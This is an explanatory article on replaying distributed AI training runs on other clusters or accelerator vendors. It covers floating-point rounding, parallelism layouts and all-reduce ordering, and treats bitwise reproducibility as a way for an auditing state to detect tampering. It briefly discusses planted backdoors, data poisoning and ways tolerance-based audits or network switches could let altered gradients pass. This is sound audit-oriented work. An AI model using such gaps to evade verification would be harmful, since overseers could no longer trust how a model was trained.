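# Replaying a distributed training run on a different cluster or accelerator vendor

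## What replaying a training run means, and what counts as the same result

Training a large AI model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input, in many thousands of small steps. A run can keep hundreds or thousands of chips busy for weeks. To replay a run is to repeat all or part of it from the same starting weights, data and code, and compare the result with the original. Engineers do this to track down bugs. An outsider can do it as an audit, because if the declared data and code really produced the published weights, they should produce the same weights again. The replayed weights usually don't match exactly, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on how many chips shared the work, how the network connected them and which company made them.

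Such an audit is most useful where several parties pay for a model and only one of them houses the machines. Seven European states launched a similar arrangement on 2 December 2026, which the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) presents as a public-private venture. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland are considering contributing 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years in public computing centres. AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in the GPU market, is a founding partner. The launch document names neither the sites nor each state's share of the hours, so there is no guarantee yet that the members' machines will be alike. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start.

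Suppose a laboratory like this trains a model on a cluster in one member state, and another member state wants to know whether insiders altered the model during training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) addresses a commercial version of this problem, in which a start-up pays a service to train a model and later becomes suspicious. The service might have added data that spreads misinformation, planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that particular prompts trigger), or done less training than promised. Insiders at the laboratory could do the same things. In the paper's scheme, an auditor repeats the training on its own hardware. Here the auditor is the second member state, and its hardware may well be of a different make.

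Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a multinational effort to build AI with human-level general ability, in which each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights. This would make it hard for one member to take the model, but it would not show the others how the weights were produced.

### One step of training

Pretraining, the main phase of training a language model, repeats one procedure, called a step. Each step starts with a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the model processes the batch layer by layer, mostly by multiplying the incoming numbers by matrices of weights, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly the model did. It is the average, over the batch, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came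 next. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each weight.

Last, the optimizer updates the weights. A common one, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight *w*: *m*, of its gradient *g*, and *v*, of the gradient's square. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a language model of 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could replay any step of it. With their settings, and leaving out some corrections, the update is:

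*m* ← 0.9 *m* + 0.1 *g*

*v* ← 0.95 *v* + 0.05 *g*²

*w* ← *w* − *η* · *m* / (√*v* + 10⁻⁸)

where *η*, the learning rate, sets how far the weights move.

The next step starts from the new weights and averages. If *S*ₜ is the weights and averages after step *t*, and *B*ₜ is the next batch, then *S*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*S*ₜ, *B*ₜ), where *F* is the whole procedure above. The OPEN-1B run applies *F* 80,957 times, mostly to batches of about 4.7 million tokens. A difference in the last digit at step 10 therefore feeds into step 11 and every step after it.

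This arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and Google's TPUs. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one operation on an accelerator, such as a matrix multiplication. On a GPU, thousands of threads execute a kernel in parallel. One accelerator would take far too long to finish a training run, so engineers divide the batch, and often the model too, among a cluster of accelerators that exchange partial results over a network in every step. OPEN-1B is small by current standards, but training it still took about four weeks on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, in six machines of eight.

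A checkpoint is a saved copy of *S*ₜ. Gensyn published one for every 100 steps, so an auditor can replay part of the run by loading one checkpoint, training up to the next, and comparing the result with it. Each checkpoint has to include *m* and *v*, because a replay from the weights alone would start with the wrong averages, and its first update would differ even without tampering.

### Rounding, and why grouping matters

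Most of the arithmetic in a training step is multiplying and adding. In OPEN-1B, each number a matrix multiplication produces is typically a sum of 2,048 products, and the gradient of a single weight in such a matrix is a sum of contributions from every token in the batch.

Computers mostly store these numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, a fixed number of significant digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the point. This format can represent only some numbers exactly, so when the result of an operation falls between two of them, the chip rounds it to one, normally the nearest.

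A machine that keeps three significant digits can get different sums for 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it adds from left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 is 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding the other 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 exactly, and 1.00 + 0.008 is 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

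1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

The machine rounded every addition correctly in both cases. Floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the terms differently can change the answer. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formula for the error of one addition, fl(*a* + *b*) = (*a* + *b*)(1 + *δ*), where fl means "the rounded result of" and the size of *δ* is at most a limit fixed by the number format. The error depends on *a* and *b*, and regrouping a sum makes the chip add different pairs, with different errors.

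IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, specifies how to round each operation, but it doesn't require two machines to add a long list of numbers in the same order. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) points out that the hardware and the software that picks the kernel determine the order, and the model's author has no control over it.

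Rounding to a coarser format hides most small differences and enlarges a few. Srivastava and colleagues give an example in formats that real chips use, adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic and rounding the sum to 16 bits. Depending on the order of addition, the result is 23.375 or 23.390625, which are neighbours in the 16-bit format. The true sum lies almost exactly halfway between them, so a tiny error in the 32-bit result changes which one it rounds to. With 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the two orders also give different 32-bit sums, but both round to the same 16-bit number.

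Five formats recur in work on replay:

| Format | What it holds |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 bits, 24 of them significant: about seven decimal digits, for magnitudes from about 10⁻³⁸ to 3 × 10³⁸ |
| BF16 | 16 bits: much the same range as FP32, but only 8 significant bits, or between two and three decimal digits |
| FP8 | 8 bits, with three or four significant bits depending on the variant |
| FP4 | 4 bits: only 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6; in the MXFP4 version, each block of 32 numbers shares a scale |
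| INT8 | 8 bits: whole numbers from −128 to 127, plus a scale; adding them in a wide enough integer involves no rounding |

Training runs mix these number formats. OPEN-1B keeps its weights in BF16, does most of its matrix multiplications in INT8 and adds up the products as 32-bit integers. Its optimizer works in FP32 and rounds each weight back to BF16 once per step. The precision of the three-digit machine above is therefore close to that of a modern model's stored weights.

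### Deterministic is weaker than cross-hardware reproducible

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits every time on the same machines with the same software and settings. It is cross-hardware reproducible if it gives the same bits on different kinds of chip, such as an NVIDIA GPU and an AMD GPU. Donaghy and colleagues complain that people often conflate the two. In the three-digit example, a machine that always adds from the left gets 1.00 every time, while one that always starts with the last pair gets 1.01 every time. Both machines are deterministic, even though their results differ.

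Engineers can make a training run deterministic, though this slows training. They fix the random seed, forbid kernels whose threads add numbers in whatever order they finish, and stop the software from switching kernels between runs. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as a case where a frontier developer made its training stack deterministic from end to end. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an argument from the US Software Engineering Institute that the irreproducibility of machine learning is largely a "myth", because careful seeding and control of concurrency can make results reproducible. That seems about right for runs on a single platform.

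A training run does not reliably give identical results on a different chip. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of GPU with the same software version, the same seed and the library's deterministic settings switched on, and the runs still diverged. All three GPUs came from NVIDIA, so this was a less demanding test than a change of vendor. Much of this training runs in the software framework PyTorch, whose developers do not guarantee identical results across releases, individual commits or platforms (*Reproducibility*, 2026).

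The member state has a further difficulty, which is that its cluster will probably differ in size as well as make. In AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, full determinism generally requires the same number of GPUs, the same division of work among them and the same library versions. So even a member that bought identical chips, but fewer of them, could end up with different bits. (The guide also uses "reproducible" for a run with a fixed seed on unchanged hardware, which is weaker than either sense above. The vocabulary in this field is a mess.)

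Rhyner and colleagues split the goal further, into getting the same result across repeated runs, across ways of dividing the work, and across vendors. The first is often enough for a laboratory's own engineers, but the member state needs the other two at once. *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of how to reproduce GPU arithmetic on other machines, separates differences caused by the order of operations in software from those caused by the chip's design. Fixing the order of every addition would help a lot, but it would remove only the first kind.

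### Three standards of sameness

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for debugging training runs at ByteDance, sets out three levels of agreement between a replay and the original run: similar behaviour, numbers within a tolerance, and a bitwise match. The scale was meant for finding bugs. It also works for tampering, although someone who tampers can deliberately make changes that the check would miss.

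Similar behaviour means that the two models score about the same on tests, or that their loss curves look statistically alike. This is the least demanding standard, and meeting it would show the member state that the declared recipe yields a model of about the declared quality. It is poor evidence against tampering, because a backdoor can stay inactive during every ordinary test. Donaghy and colleagues cite research in which a few data points were enough to plant one. Honest runs can also differ in ways their scores don't show. Srivastava and colleagues found that models trained on different GPU types can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

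The middle standard compares weights, gradients or intermediate results and accepts any difference below a set tolerance. A pass would show the member state that the replay differs little from the original, but it is harder to tell whether a small difference has an innocent cause. Zhou and colleagues note that a difference of 10⁻⁴ may be harmless in a model's raw output scores but a sign of a serious bug when it appears in the loss, so no single threshold suits a whole run. A tight tolerance raises false alarms over ordinary rounding differences, while a loose one misses small systematic errors, such as a gradient with a few rows missing, and presumably small deliberate changes as well. Srivastava and colleagues add that cheats can forge the records used in weight-comparing audits such as "proof-of-learning", because those audits have to allow for unintentional error.

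A bitwise match requires no agreement on how close two results must be. It is also easy to check without transferring the weights, because each side can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that for practical purposes changes if any bit of the file changes, and compare it with the other's. If the member state loads a checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared batches on chips it controls, and reproduces the laboratory's next checkpoint bit for bit, then that segment followed from the declared inputs. An undeclared document in a batch or a small change to a few weights would almost certainly have produced a different checkpoint. If auditors reproduce every segment this way, from the first step to the last, the final weights follow from the declared starting point. Replaying a sample of segments supports only a claim about that sample.

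Even a full match establishes only that the laboratory used the data and code it declared. It would not detect an insider who poisoned the data before anyone declared it. Donaghy and colleagues similarly write that a bitwise audit does not remove bias from a model, though it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be there. The member state would still have to inspect the data and read the code.

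A mismatch is much harder to interpret. It is evidence against the laboratory only if an honest replay would have matched, and an honest replay using ordinary software on another make of chip would almost certainly fail to match too. The member state can infer nothing from such a mismatch until someone removes the rounding differences or finds a way to reproduce them.

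## How dividing a run among accelerators changes its arithmetic

A member state with fewer chips than the laboratory has to divide the work differently, even if the chips are identical. Most ways of dividing the work split long sums into pieces. Each accelerator adds up its own piece and rounds, and then the accelerators combine the rounded totals. Splitting the sums at different points groups the additions differently, which changes the last digits of the result. Engineers call the division of model and data, among accelerators and within each one, the parallelism layout. Large runs use several kinds of division at once.

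### Data parallelism and micro-batches

In data parallelism, every accelerator holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The sum at stake is the gradient. Take the weight *w*ₖₙ that connects input *k* of a layer to output *n*. If *x*ₘₖ is the value of input *k* for token *m*, and *g*ₘₙ is the rate at which the loss changes with output *n* for that token, then

gradient of *w*ₖₙ = Σₘ *x*ₘₖ · *g*ₘₙ

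where *m* runs over every token in the batch. Each accelerator adds the terms for its own tokens. An all-reduce, a network operation that adds up one partial result from each accelerator and gives all of them the total, does the rest (in an order that is a further source of variation). A batch of 4.7 million tokens, the size in the OPEN-1B run, comes to about 98,000 tokens for each of 48 GPUs, but about 590,000 for each of eight.

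An accelerator that lacks the memory for its whole share processes it in micro-batches, one after another, and adds up their gradients, which divides the sum further. Eight GPUs could recreate the 48 original pieces by each running six micro-batches of 98,000 tokens, but they would group the additions differently. Each GPU would first add its own six gradients, and the GPUs would then add their eight totals across the network, whereas the original run added all 48 across the network.

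The loss is an average, so the software also has to divide by the number of tokens. If it divides each partial gradient before the all-reduce, it rounds each quotient separately. Rhyner and colleagues point out that dividing this early is safe only when the divisor is a power of two, because that changes only the exponent. For any other divisor, the software has to divide after the sum is complete.

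With MXFP4, changing where the tokens are divided can change the numbers being added as well as their order. Each block of 32 numbers shares a scale that depends on the largest of them. If one GPU processes 96 tokens in one batch, the blocks along the token dimension cover tokens 1–32, 33–64 and 65–96. Splitting the tokens into two micro-batches of 48 moves the block boundaries, so some tokens share a scale with different neighbours and can round to different 4-bit values.

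### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism divides the weight matrices. A layer multiplies its inputs *x* by a matrix *W*, so each output is a sum over the inputs, *o*ₙ = Σₖ *x*ₖ*w*ₖₙ. The backward pass computes the gradient for each input, which the previous layer needs, as a sum over the outputs, *e*ₖ = Σₙ *g*ₙ*w*ₖₙ, where *g*ₙ is the gradient for output *n*. The forward pass therefore adds down a column of *W* and the backward pass along a row.

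To see what a split does, let every *x* and every *g* equal 1, and let *W* be

| | out 1 | out 2 | out 3 | out 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in 1 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| in 2 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in 3 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in 4 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first output and the first input's gradient are both 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004, which is exactly 1.012. The three-digit machine from the earlier example gets 1.00 when it adds the terms in order. If two GPUs with the same precision split the sum, one adds the first two terms and gets 1.00, the other adds the last two and gets 0.008, and adding these results gives 1.01.

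| Layout | First output (forward) | First input's gradient (backward) |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two GPUs, each with two columns | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Two GPUs, each with two rows | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Splitting a matrix by columns keeps the forward sums whole but divides the backward ones, and splitting by rows does the opposite. The split sums are more accurate here, but an auditor needs to reproduce the original bits. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in language models, where the matrices that open each attention or feed-forward block are split by columns and the ones that close it are split by rows. Each GPU can then feed its partial outputs from the opening matrices directly into the closing one without sending them over the network. Changing the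 tensor-parallel degree, the number of GPUs that share each matrix, therefore alters sums in both passes.

Splitting by columns may change the results of the forward pass, because each GPU multiplies a smaller matrix and its library may pick a different kernel. In an earlier post, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe the same effect with batch size, where changing the size makes the software use different block sizes and so add numbers in a different order.

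Rhyner and colleagues tested whether the number of GPUs affects the losses when no sum is split between GPUs. They divided each matrix multiplication among four GPUs by rows of its output, and divided the attention heads among the GPUs too, so each sum stayed on one GPU. With ordinary vendor kernels, the four-GPU losses matched the one-GPU losses on both AMD and NVIDIA chips, though the losses still differed between the two vendors.

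### Context parallelism

In attention, the part of the model that lets each token draw on other tokens, the output for token *i* is a weighted average of vectors *v*ⱼ from the tokens it attends to:

*o*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ, with *w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ)

*s*ᵢⱼ is the relevance score of token *j* to token *i*. Context parallelism gives each GPU a stretch of the text, which splits the sums in the numerator and denominator across GPUs. In the backward pass, it also splits the gradient sums over the same tokens.

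Even on a single GPU, attention kernels process text in blocks. To keep the exponentials within range, they subtract the largest score seen so far from each score. When a new block contains a larger score, they multiply the running totals by exp(old maximum − new maximum). These multiplications also introduce rounding error, and where they happen depends on where the blocks begin.

### Pipeline parallelism and mixture of experts

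Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU several whole layers and passes the intermediate results from one GPU to the next, so the sums inside a layer are not split across GPUs. In *FlexTrain* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study from ByteDance and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), changing the number of pipeline stages left the loss identical in every bit, while changing the number of data-parallel copies made it visibly diverge.

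AMD's guide nevertheless tells users to hold the number of stages constant. This is sensible because other things tend to change with it. A pipeline needs several micro-batches in flight to keep all its stages busy, so engineers who add stages often change the micro-batch count, which regroups the gradient sum and may change the factor that scales the loss. Many runs also clip gradients, which means the optimizer shrinks the whole gradient by a common factor if it is too long. Computing that length requires summing the squares of all the model's gradients, which a pipeline spreads across different GPUs. Rhyner and colleagues list the sum used for clipping among those that a replay has to compute identically on every layout.

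A replay can also diverge in a mixture-of-experts model's router, which sends each token to a few of many alternative sub-networks, called experts. Zhang and colleagues warn that a tiny change in the router's probabilities can send a token to entirely different experts. This happens only when two experts are nearly tied, but then a difference in the last digit is enough. The gradient of an expert's weights is a sum over the tokens that reached it, so a change in routing also changes which terms are summed.

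### Data order and random draws

Some of the dependence on layout has nothing to do with rounding, and would remain if chips did exact arithmetic.

Most simply, changing the number of workers can change the batches. If four workers each shuffle a quarter of the dataset, two workers that each shuffle half will form different batches. Some elastic training systems, which let a job grow or shrink while it runs, also adjust the batch size or learning rate to suit the number of GPUs. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *EasyScale* by training ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, and changing only the number of GPUs. After 100 passes through the data, overall accuracy varied by 0.6% with one such system and 2.8% with another, and accuracy on single classes varied by up to 7.4% and 17.3%, respectively.

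Dividing a run among GPUs can also change its random numbers. A run draws these for its starting weights, for shuffling, and for dropout, which switches off a random selection of values in each step. A GPU generates many random numbers in parallel, and each one depends on a seed, an offset and the index of the thread that generates it. If one GPU would draw 7, 2, 1, 9, two GPUs sharing the job should draw 7, 2 and 1, 9. *veScale* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training frameworks Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed and Google's JAX instead give each GPU its own seed, so the second GPU draws unrelated numbers. The TorchTitan framework gives each GPU its own offset, which also produces the wrong sequence.

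The veScale paper compares starting weights made on eight devices with those made on one. The weights came from a normal distribution with a spread of 0.025, and the average difference was 0.0197 for both models and both frameworks tested, about as large as the weights themselves. The veScale system treats all the GPUs as parts of one imaginary GPU, and each thread computes the number that the matching thread of the imaginary GPU would have drawn. This gives the same random numbers on any number of devices, but it doesn't control the order of additions.

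An auditor who starts from a published checkpoint does not need to reproduce the initial weights, but still has to match the batches and any dropout at every step.

### Two GPUs against four

Rhyner and colleagues measured the effect of changing only the layout. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 8 billion weights, on educational web text using tensor parallelism on two GPUs and on four, in both BF16 and MXFP4. In each format, a repeat of the two-GPU run matched the original bit for bit, but the four-GPU run did not.

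Before training, they also counted how many of the model's next-token predictions differed between the two layouts. Under MXFP4, 18 times as many predictions differed as under BF16, probably because 4-bit values are so far apart that a number pushed across a rounding boundary changes by a large fraction of its size.

Another of their experiments changed the layout during a run. The model trained for 200 steps on AMD GPUs, in five segments of 40 steps: one GPU, four data-parallel copies, two-way context parallelism, four-way tensor parallelism, and two data-parallel copies. With ordinary MXFP4 arithmetic, the loss departed from that of an uninterrupted one-GPU run at step 41, just after the first change, and never returned to it. The gap reached 4.2% on web text and 3.0% on source code. Control runs that stopped and restarted at the same steps but stayed on one GPU matched exactly, which rules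 out the checkpoints as the cause. (The same schedule under CertiSum, the authors' method for adding without intermediate rounding, also matched exactly.)

The gap between the two formats suggests that the member state's problem will grow as laboratories move training to 4-bit arithmetic to save money.

### Making the order independent of the layout

If the trouble is that a new layout regroups the sums, one remedy is to choose a single grouping in advance and make every layout follow it. Zhang and colleagues do this for tensor parallelism with what they call Tree-Based Invariant Kernels. They cut each long sum into equal pieces, with 256 terms in each for BF16, and add the pieces in pairs, then the pairs in pairs, and so on. For eight pieces, the order is always

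((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8))

One GPU computes all of this. With two GPUs, each computes one of the outer brackets and the network adds the two results. With four, each GPU adds one pair and the network does the remaining additions in the same order. Every layout performs the same additions on the same numbers, so the rounding errors are the same. The proof requires the number of GPUs to be a power of two, because each GPU's share is a complete branch of the tree only in that case. When the number of pieces is not a power of two, the kernel first adds them in small groups and then builds the tree on the groups.

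The tree is used only for matrices that split by rows. Matrices that split by columns use "batch-invariant" kernels from Thinking Machines Lab, which keep the same block size whatever the batch. Four open models were tested on competition mathematics problems, mostly under 12 combinations of tensor-parallel degree and batch size. On one of the two problem sets, Qwen3-8B with standard kernels gave 12 different outputs per problem, one for each combination. Batch-invariant kernels alone cut this to about eight, and adding the tree cut it to one. Together they made the model 22% to 63% slower than ordinary BF16 on four GPUs, with the tree accounting for 5 to 30 percentage points of that. The paper describes its kernels as unoptimised, so the slowdown could shrink.

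This method covers only the forward pass, which is enough for its goal of having an engine that generates text and an engine that trains on it compute the same probabilities. A replay of pretraining also has to reproduce the gradient sum over tokens and the sums that column splitting divides among accelerators in the backward pass. The same addition tree could presumably serve for both, but somebody would have to build and test it. The method also fixes only the order of additions, and its tests compared layouts within each of two NVIDIA GPU types, not across them.

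EasyScale covers data parallelism in both the forward and backward passes. The user fixes the number of logical workers at the start, say 48, and each keeps a permanent number, its own share of the data and its own random state. The system then runs those 48 workers on however many GPUs are available. A GPU with six workers runs both passes for one, moves its gradient to main memory, and starts the next. The six can share one copy of the weights because the weights don't change until the end of the step. When all 48 workers have finished, the system combines the gradients by worker number, as 48 separate GPUs would have done, and updates the weights once.

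Li, Xiao and colleagues found another dependence in the software that sends gradients over the network. The software packs gradients into buckets, and PyTorch rearranges the buckets after the first step according to the order in which gradients arrive. A restarted job could therefore pack gradients differently and add them in another order. EasyScale saves the packing list in the checkpoint and restores it before training resumes.

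The EasyScale paper reports negligible overhead when only the number of identical GPUs changes, and Rhyner and colleagues put it below 1%, though the replay still takes proportionally longer on fewer GPUs. Moving between different NVIDIA GPU types adds more overhead, because EasyScale has to force all of them to use the same low-level kernels. Rhyner and colleagues give an overhead of 236% for image networks. EasyScale's tests moved eight models from four GPUs to two, and then to a mix of two GPU types, for 100 steps each. The language models among them, BERT and Electra, are tiny by current standards. The main limitation is that every logical worker holds the whole model on one GPU, so EasyScale can't replay models that need tensor or pipeline parallelism to fit in memory. *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes it as a data-parallel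 system only.

FlexTrain suits larger models and takes the easier route of changing only the number of pipeline stages, which splits no sum. It adds stages when GPUs are idle and removes them when other jobs need the machines, while keeping the data-parallel and tensor-parallel degrees fixed. This made training up to 1.73 times as fast as with jobs of fixed size. Cai and colleagues also offer a mode that changes the number of data-parallel copies, which makes training up to 2.27 times as fast but gives up consistent results. They decided against changing the tensor, context or expert degrees, which they considered complicated and thought would require a lot of communication.

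A member state could use the same idea to replay a run on fewer GPUs, within limits. If the laboratory used 1,024 GPUs as 16 data-parallel copies, each split eight ways by tensor parallelism and across eight pipeline stages, then removing the pipeline would leave 128 GPUs. Each would have to hold eight times as many layers, which may not fit in memory. Running the 16 copies in turn on the same GPUs, as EasyScale does with its workers, would save GPUs without needing much more memory, but the replay would be slower. A system could in principle combine the two approaches, but according to *ElasWave* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), no earlier system kept both the parameters and the computation consistent after a change of size while also recovering quickly and running fast. None of the three methods here handles a change in the context-parallel degree, and none makes an AMD GPU produce the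 same results as an NVIDIA one.

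## The order in which a cluster adds up partial results

A replay can recreate every partial gradient of the original run and still get a different total, because the total also depends on the order in which the GPUs add them across the network. The standard all-reduce algorithms add in different orders, and the communication software normally chooses among them for speed.

Take four GPUs, numbered 0 to 3 (engineers call this number a GPU's rank), which keep three significant digits. Each has computed a partial gradient for the same weight:

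*a* = 1.00 on GPU 0, *b* = 0.004 on GPU 1, *c* = 0.004 on GPU 2, *d* = −1.00 on GPU 3

The exact total is 0.008. The two large terms cancel, which exaggerates the effect of rounding, but real partial gradients also have mixed signs because some tokens push a weight up and others push it down.

### Ring, tree and recursive doubling

In a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends data only to the next one, and the last sends to the first. The GPUs hold their gradients as a long list of numbers, called a buffer, and cut it into as many segments as there are GPUs. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying NCCL*, trace the steps in NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. With four GPUs it works like this:

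1. GPU 0 sends its first segment to GPU 1. At the same time, GPU 1 sends its second segment to GPU 2, GPU 2 sends its third to GPU 3, and GPU 3 sends its fourth to GPU 0.
2. Each GPU adds its own numbers to the segment it received and passes the sum on. For the first segment, GPU 1 computes *a* + *b*, GPU 2 adds *c* and GPU 3 adds *d*.
3. Each GPU now holds the finished total for one segment. The finished segments travel round the ring again, and every GPU copies them.

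The ring is fast for large buffers because it keeps all its links busy. But the sum for each segment starts at a different GPU, so each segment has its own order of addition.

In a tree all-reduce across four GPUs, GPU 1 sends its buffer to GPU 0 while GPU 3 sends its buffer to GPU 2, and both receivers add. GPU 2 then sends its subtotal to GPU 0, which adds the two subtotals and broadcasts the result. *Node-Aware Improvements to Allreduce* (2019) points out that this leaves many processors idle. Recursive doubling keeps them busy by having GPUs swap data in pairs. GPUs 0 and 1 swap buffers and both add, as do GPUs 2 and 3. GPU 0 then swaps subtotals with GPU 2, and GPU 1 with GPU 3, and each adds the two subtotals to get the total.

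| Algorithm | Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, first segment | ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d* | 0 |
| Ring, second segment | ((*b* + *c*) + *d*) + *a* | 0.008 |
| Ring, third segment | ((*c* + *d*) + *a*) + *b* | 0.008 |
| Ring, fourth segment | ((*d* + *a*) + *b*) + *c* | 0.008 |
| Tree or recursive doubling | (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*) | 0.004 |

In the first row, rounding drops *b* and *c* as each is added to the running total of 1.00. In the last row, rounding drops *b* from *a* + *b*, but *c* + *d* is exactly −0.996, so *c* still contributes to the total. The ring gives two different answers for the same four numbers, depending on their position in the buffer.

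The algorithms also differ in how much data they move. In recursive doubling, each GPU sends its whole buffer in every round. With 1,024 GPUs there are ten rounds, so each GPU sends ten buffers' worth of data. In a ring, each GPU sends each segment at most twice, once as a subtotal and once as a finished total, so it sends at most two buffers' worth.

### How NCCL chooses

NCCL makes the choice separately for each operation. According to NVIDIA's *Understanding NCCL Tuning to Accelerate GPU-to-GPU Communication*, a cost model estimates how long each option would take from inputs including the message size, the number of GPUs and servers taking part, the topology (how the GPUs and the network are connected) and the number of operations running at once. In NVIDIA's example with 32 GPUs in four servers, the tree was fastest for messages up to about 12.6 MB and the ring was fastest above that.

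In that example, NCCL's default choices were slower than they should have been, and a tuner plugin, a small add-on that overrides the cost model, fixed the problem. NVIDIA notes that cluster administrators typically maintain such a plugin and that it works without the user noticing. Two clusters with the same GPUs and the same version of NCCL can therefore add the same gradients in different orders.

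Updating the library can change the order too. NVIDIA re-tunes NCCL in newer releases, according to its *Performance and tuning* guide, and sometimes adds algorithms. Version 2.23 added one called PAT, according to its release notes, for reduce-scatter, an operation that adds up the partial results but leaves each GPU with only one segment of the total. Other vendors' libraries have their own options. An example setting in Intel's *Environment Variables* uses recursive doubling for messages up to 8 KB, the Rabenseifner algorithm up to 1 MB, and a ring for anything larger.

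### Where a gradient sits in the buffer

The training software runs one all-reduce for each bucket of gradients. In a ring all-reduce, a gradient's position in its bucket determines which GPU its sum starts at.

Suppose a bucket holds eight numbers, two in each of the four segments. The weight in the example is at position 2, in the first segment, and its total is 0. If the replay's software packs two more numbers in front of it, the weight moves to position 4, in the second segment, and its total becomes 0.008, even though the partial gradients are the same in both runs. This is why EasyScale has to save its packing list in the checkpoint. Bucket size also matters, because on the 32-GPU system above, a tree is fastest for a 10 MB bucket and a ring is fastest for a 20 MB one.

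Hu and colleagues explain that NCCL also splits each buffer among several channels, which run in parallel on different parts of the GPU. If a channel's share exceeds its working memory (4 MiB by default for large messages), the channel processes it in several rounds. The ring then divides the data in each round into segments. Changing the number of channels or the size of their working memory therefore moves the boundaries between segments, which changes the order in which some gradients are added. Both settings appear to affect only speed, so an engineer tuning a new cluster could change them without expecting a different model.

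### When the network switches do the adding

In some networks, the switches do the adding instead of the GPUs. Each switch adds up the data from the machines below it and sends a single subtotal to the next switch up. The top switch computes the total and sends it back down. Hoefler, Khalilov and colleagues (2026), in *In-Network Collective Operations*, estimate that this halves the traffic, because each machine sends its data once and receives the result once. In their model, an 8 GiB all-reduce takes 151 milliseconds instead of 352. If a training step spends 20% of its time waiting for all-reduces, the whole step would take about 11% less time.

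The wiring now determines how the terms are grouped. If GPUs 0 and 1 share a switch, and GPUs 2 and 3 share another, the network computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*) and gets 0.004. If the job scheduler instead puts GPUs 0 and 3 under one switch, and GPUs 1 and 2 under the other, the network computes (*a* + *d*) + (*b* + *c*) and gets 0.008.

Hoefler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reproducibility. Intra-job reproducibility means that additions within one job agree bit for bit. Inter-job reproducibility extends this to separate jobs with the same number of processes, and it requires the network to build the same tree each time. That is hard because a scheduler can spread the processes over the machines differently from one job to the next. Hoefler and colleagues call consistent tree ordering an open research problem and think it may be impossible for some placements. The member state's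 replay will probably run with a different number of processes, which makes reproducibility harder still.

Summing in switches can also reduce precision. An accelerator can keep a running sum in a wide register and round it once at the end, but a switch has to send its subtotal onward. A wider format uses up the bandwidth that summing in switches was meant to save, and a narrow one may add a rounding at every level of switches. Summation schemes that give the same result in any order can also double the data, which would cancel the bandwidth savings.

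A laboratory can end up using switches to add partial results without having decided to. NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*, the reference for NCCL's settings, describes NVLink SHARP (NVLS), in which the switches that connect GPUs at close range do the adding. It is available from the Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, and NCCL detects it automatically. Adding in the network between servers is off by default. AMD's *RCCL environment variables* explains that RCCL, AMD's equivalent of NCCL, accepts the NVLS setting but ignores it because it does not implement the feature. A laboratory that wants members with AMD hardware to replay its run would do well to turn NVLS off from the start.

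Adding gradients inside network switches also raises a security concern. Hoefler and colleagues point out that a switch generally must be able to read and change the data it adds, which makes end-to-end encryption difficult. Someone who controls a switch could presumably alter gradients without touching a GPU or the training code.

### Pinning the algorithm

The usual remedy is to force NCCL to use a single algorithm, most often by setting NCCL_ALGO=Ring before the run starts. AMD's deterministic mode does this automatically. The all-reduce then can't change to a tree because of bucket size or a newly tuned cost model, and network switches don't do any of the summing. AMD notes that this rules out faster algorithms. NVIDIA advises against keeping such settings in production because they prevent NCCL from choosing the best option and can break some functions.

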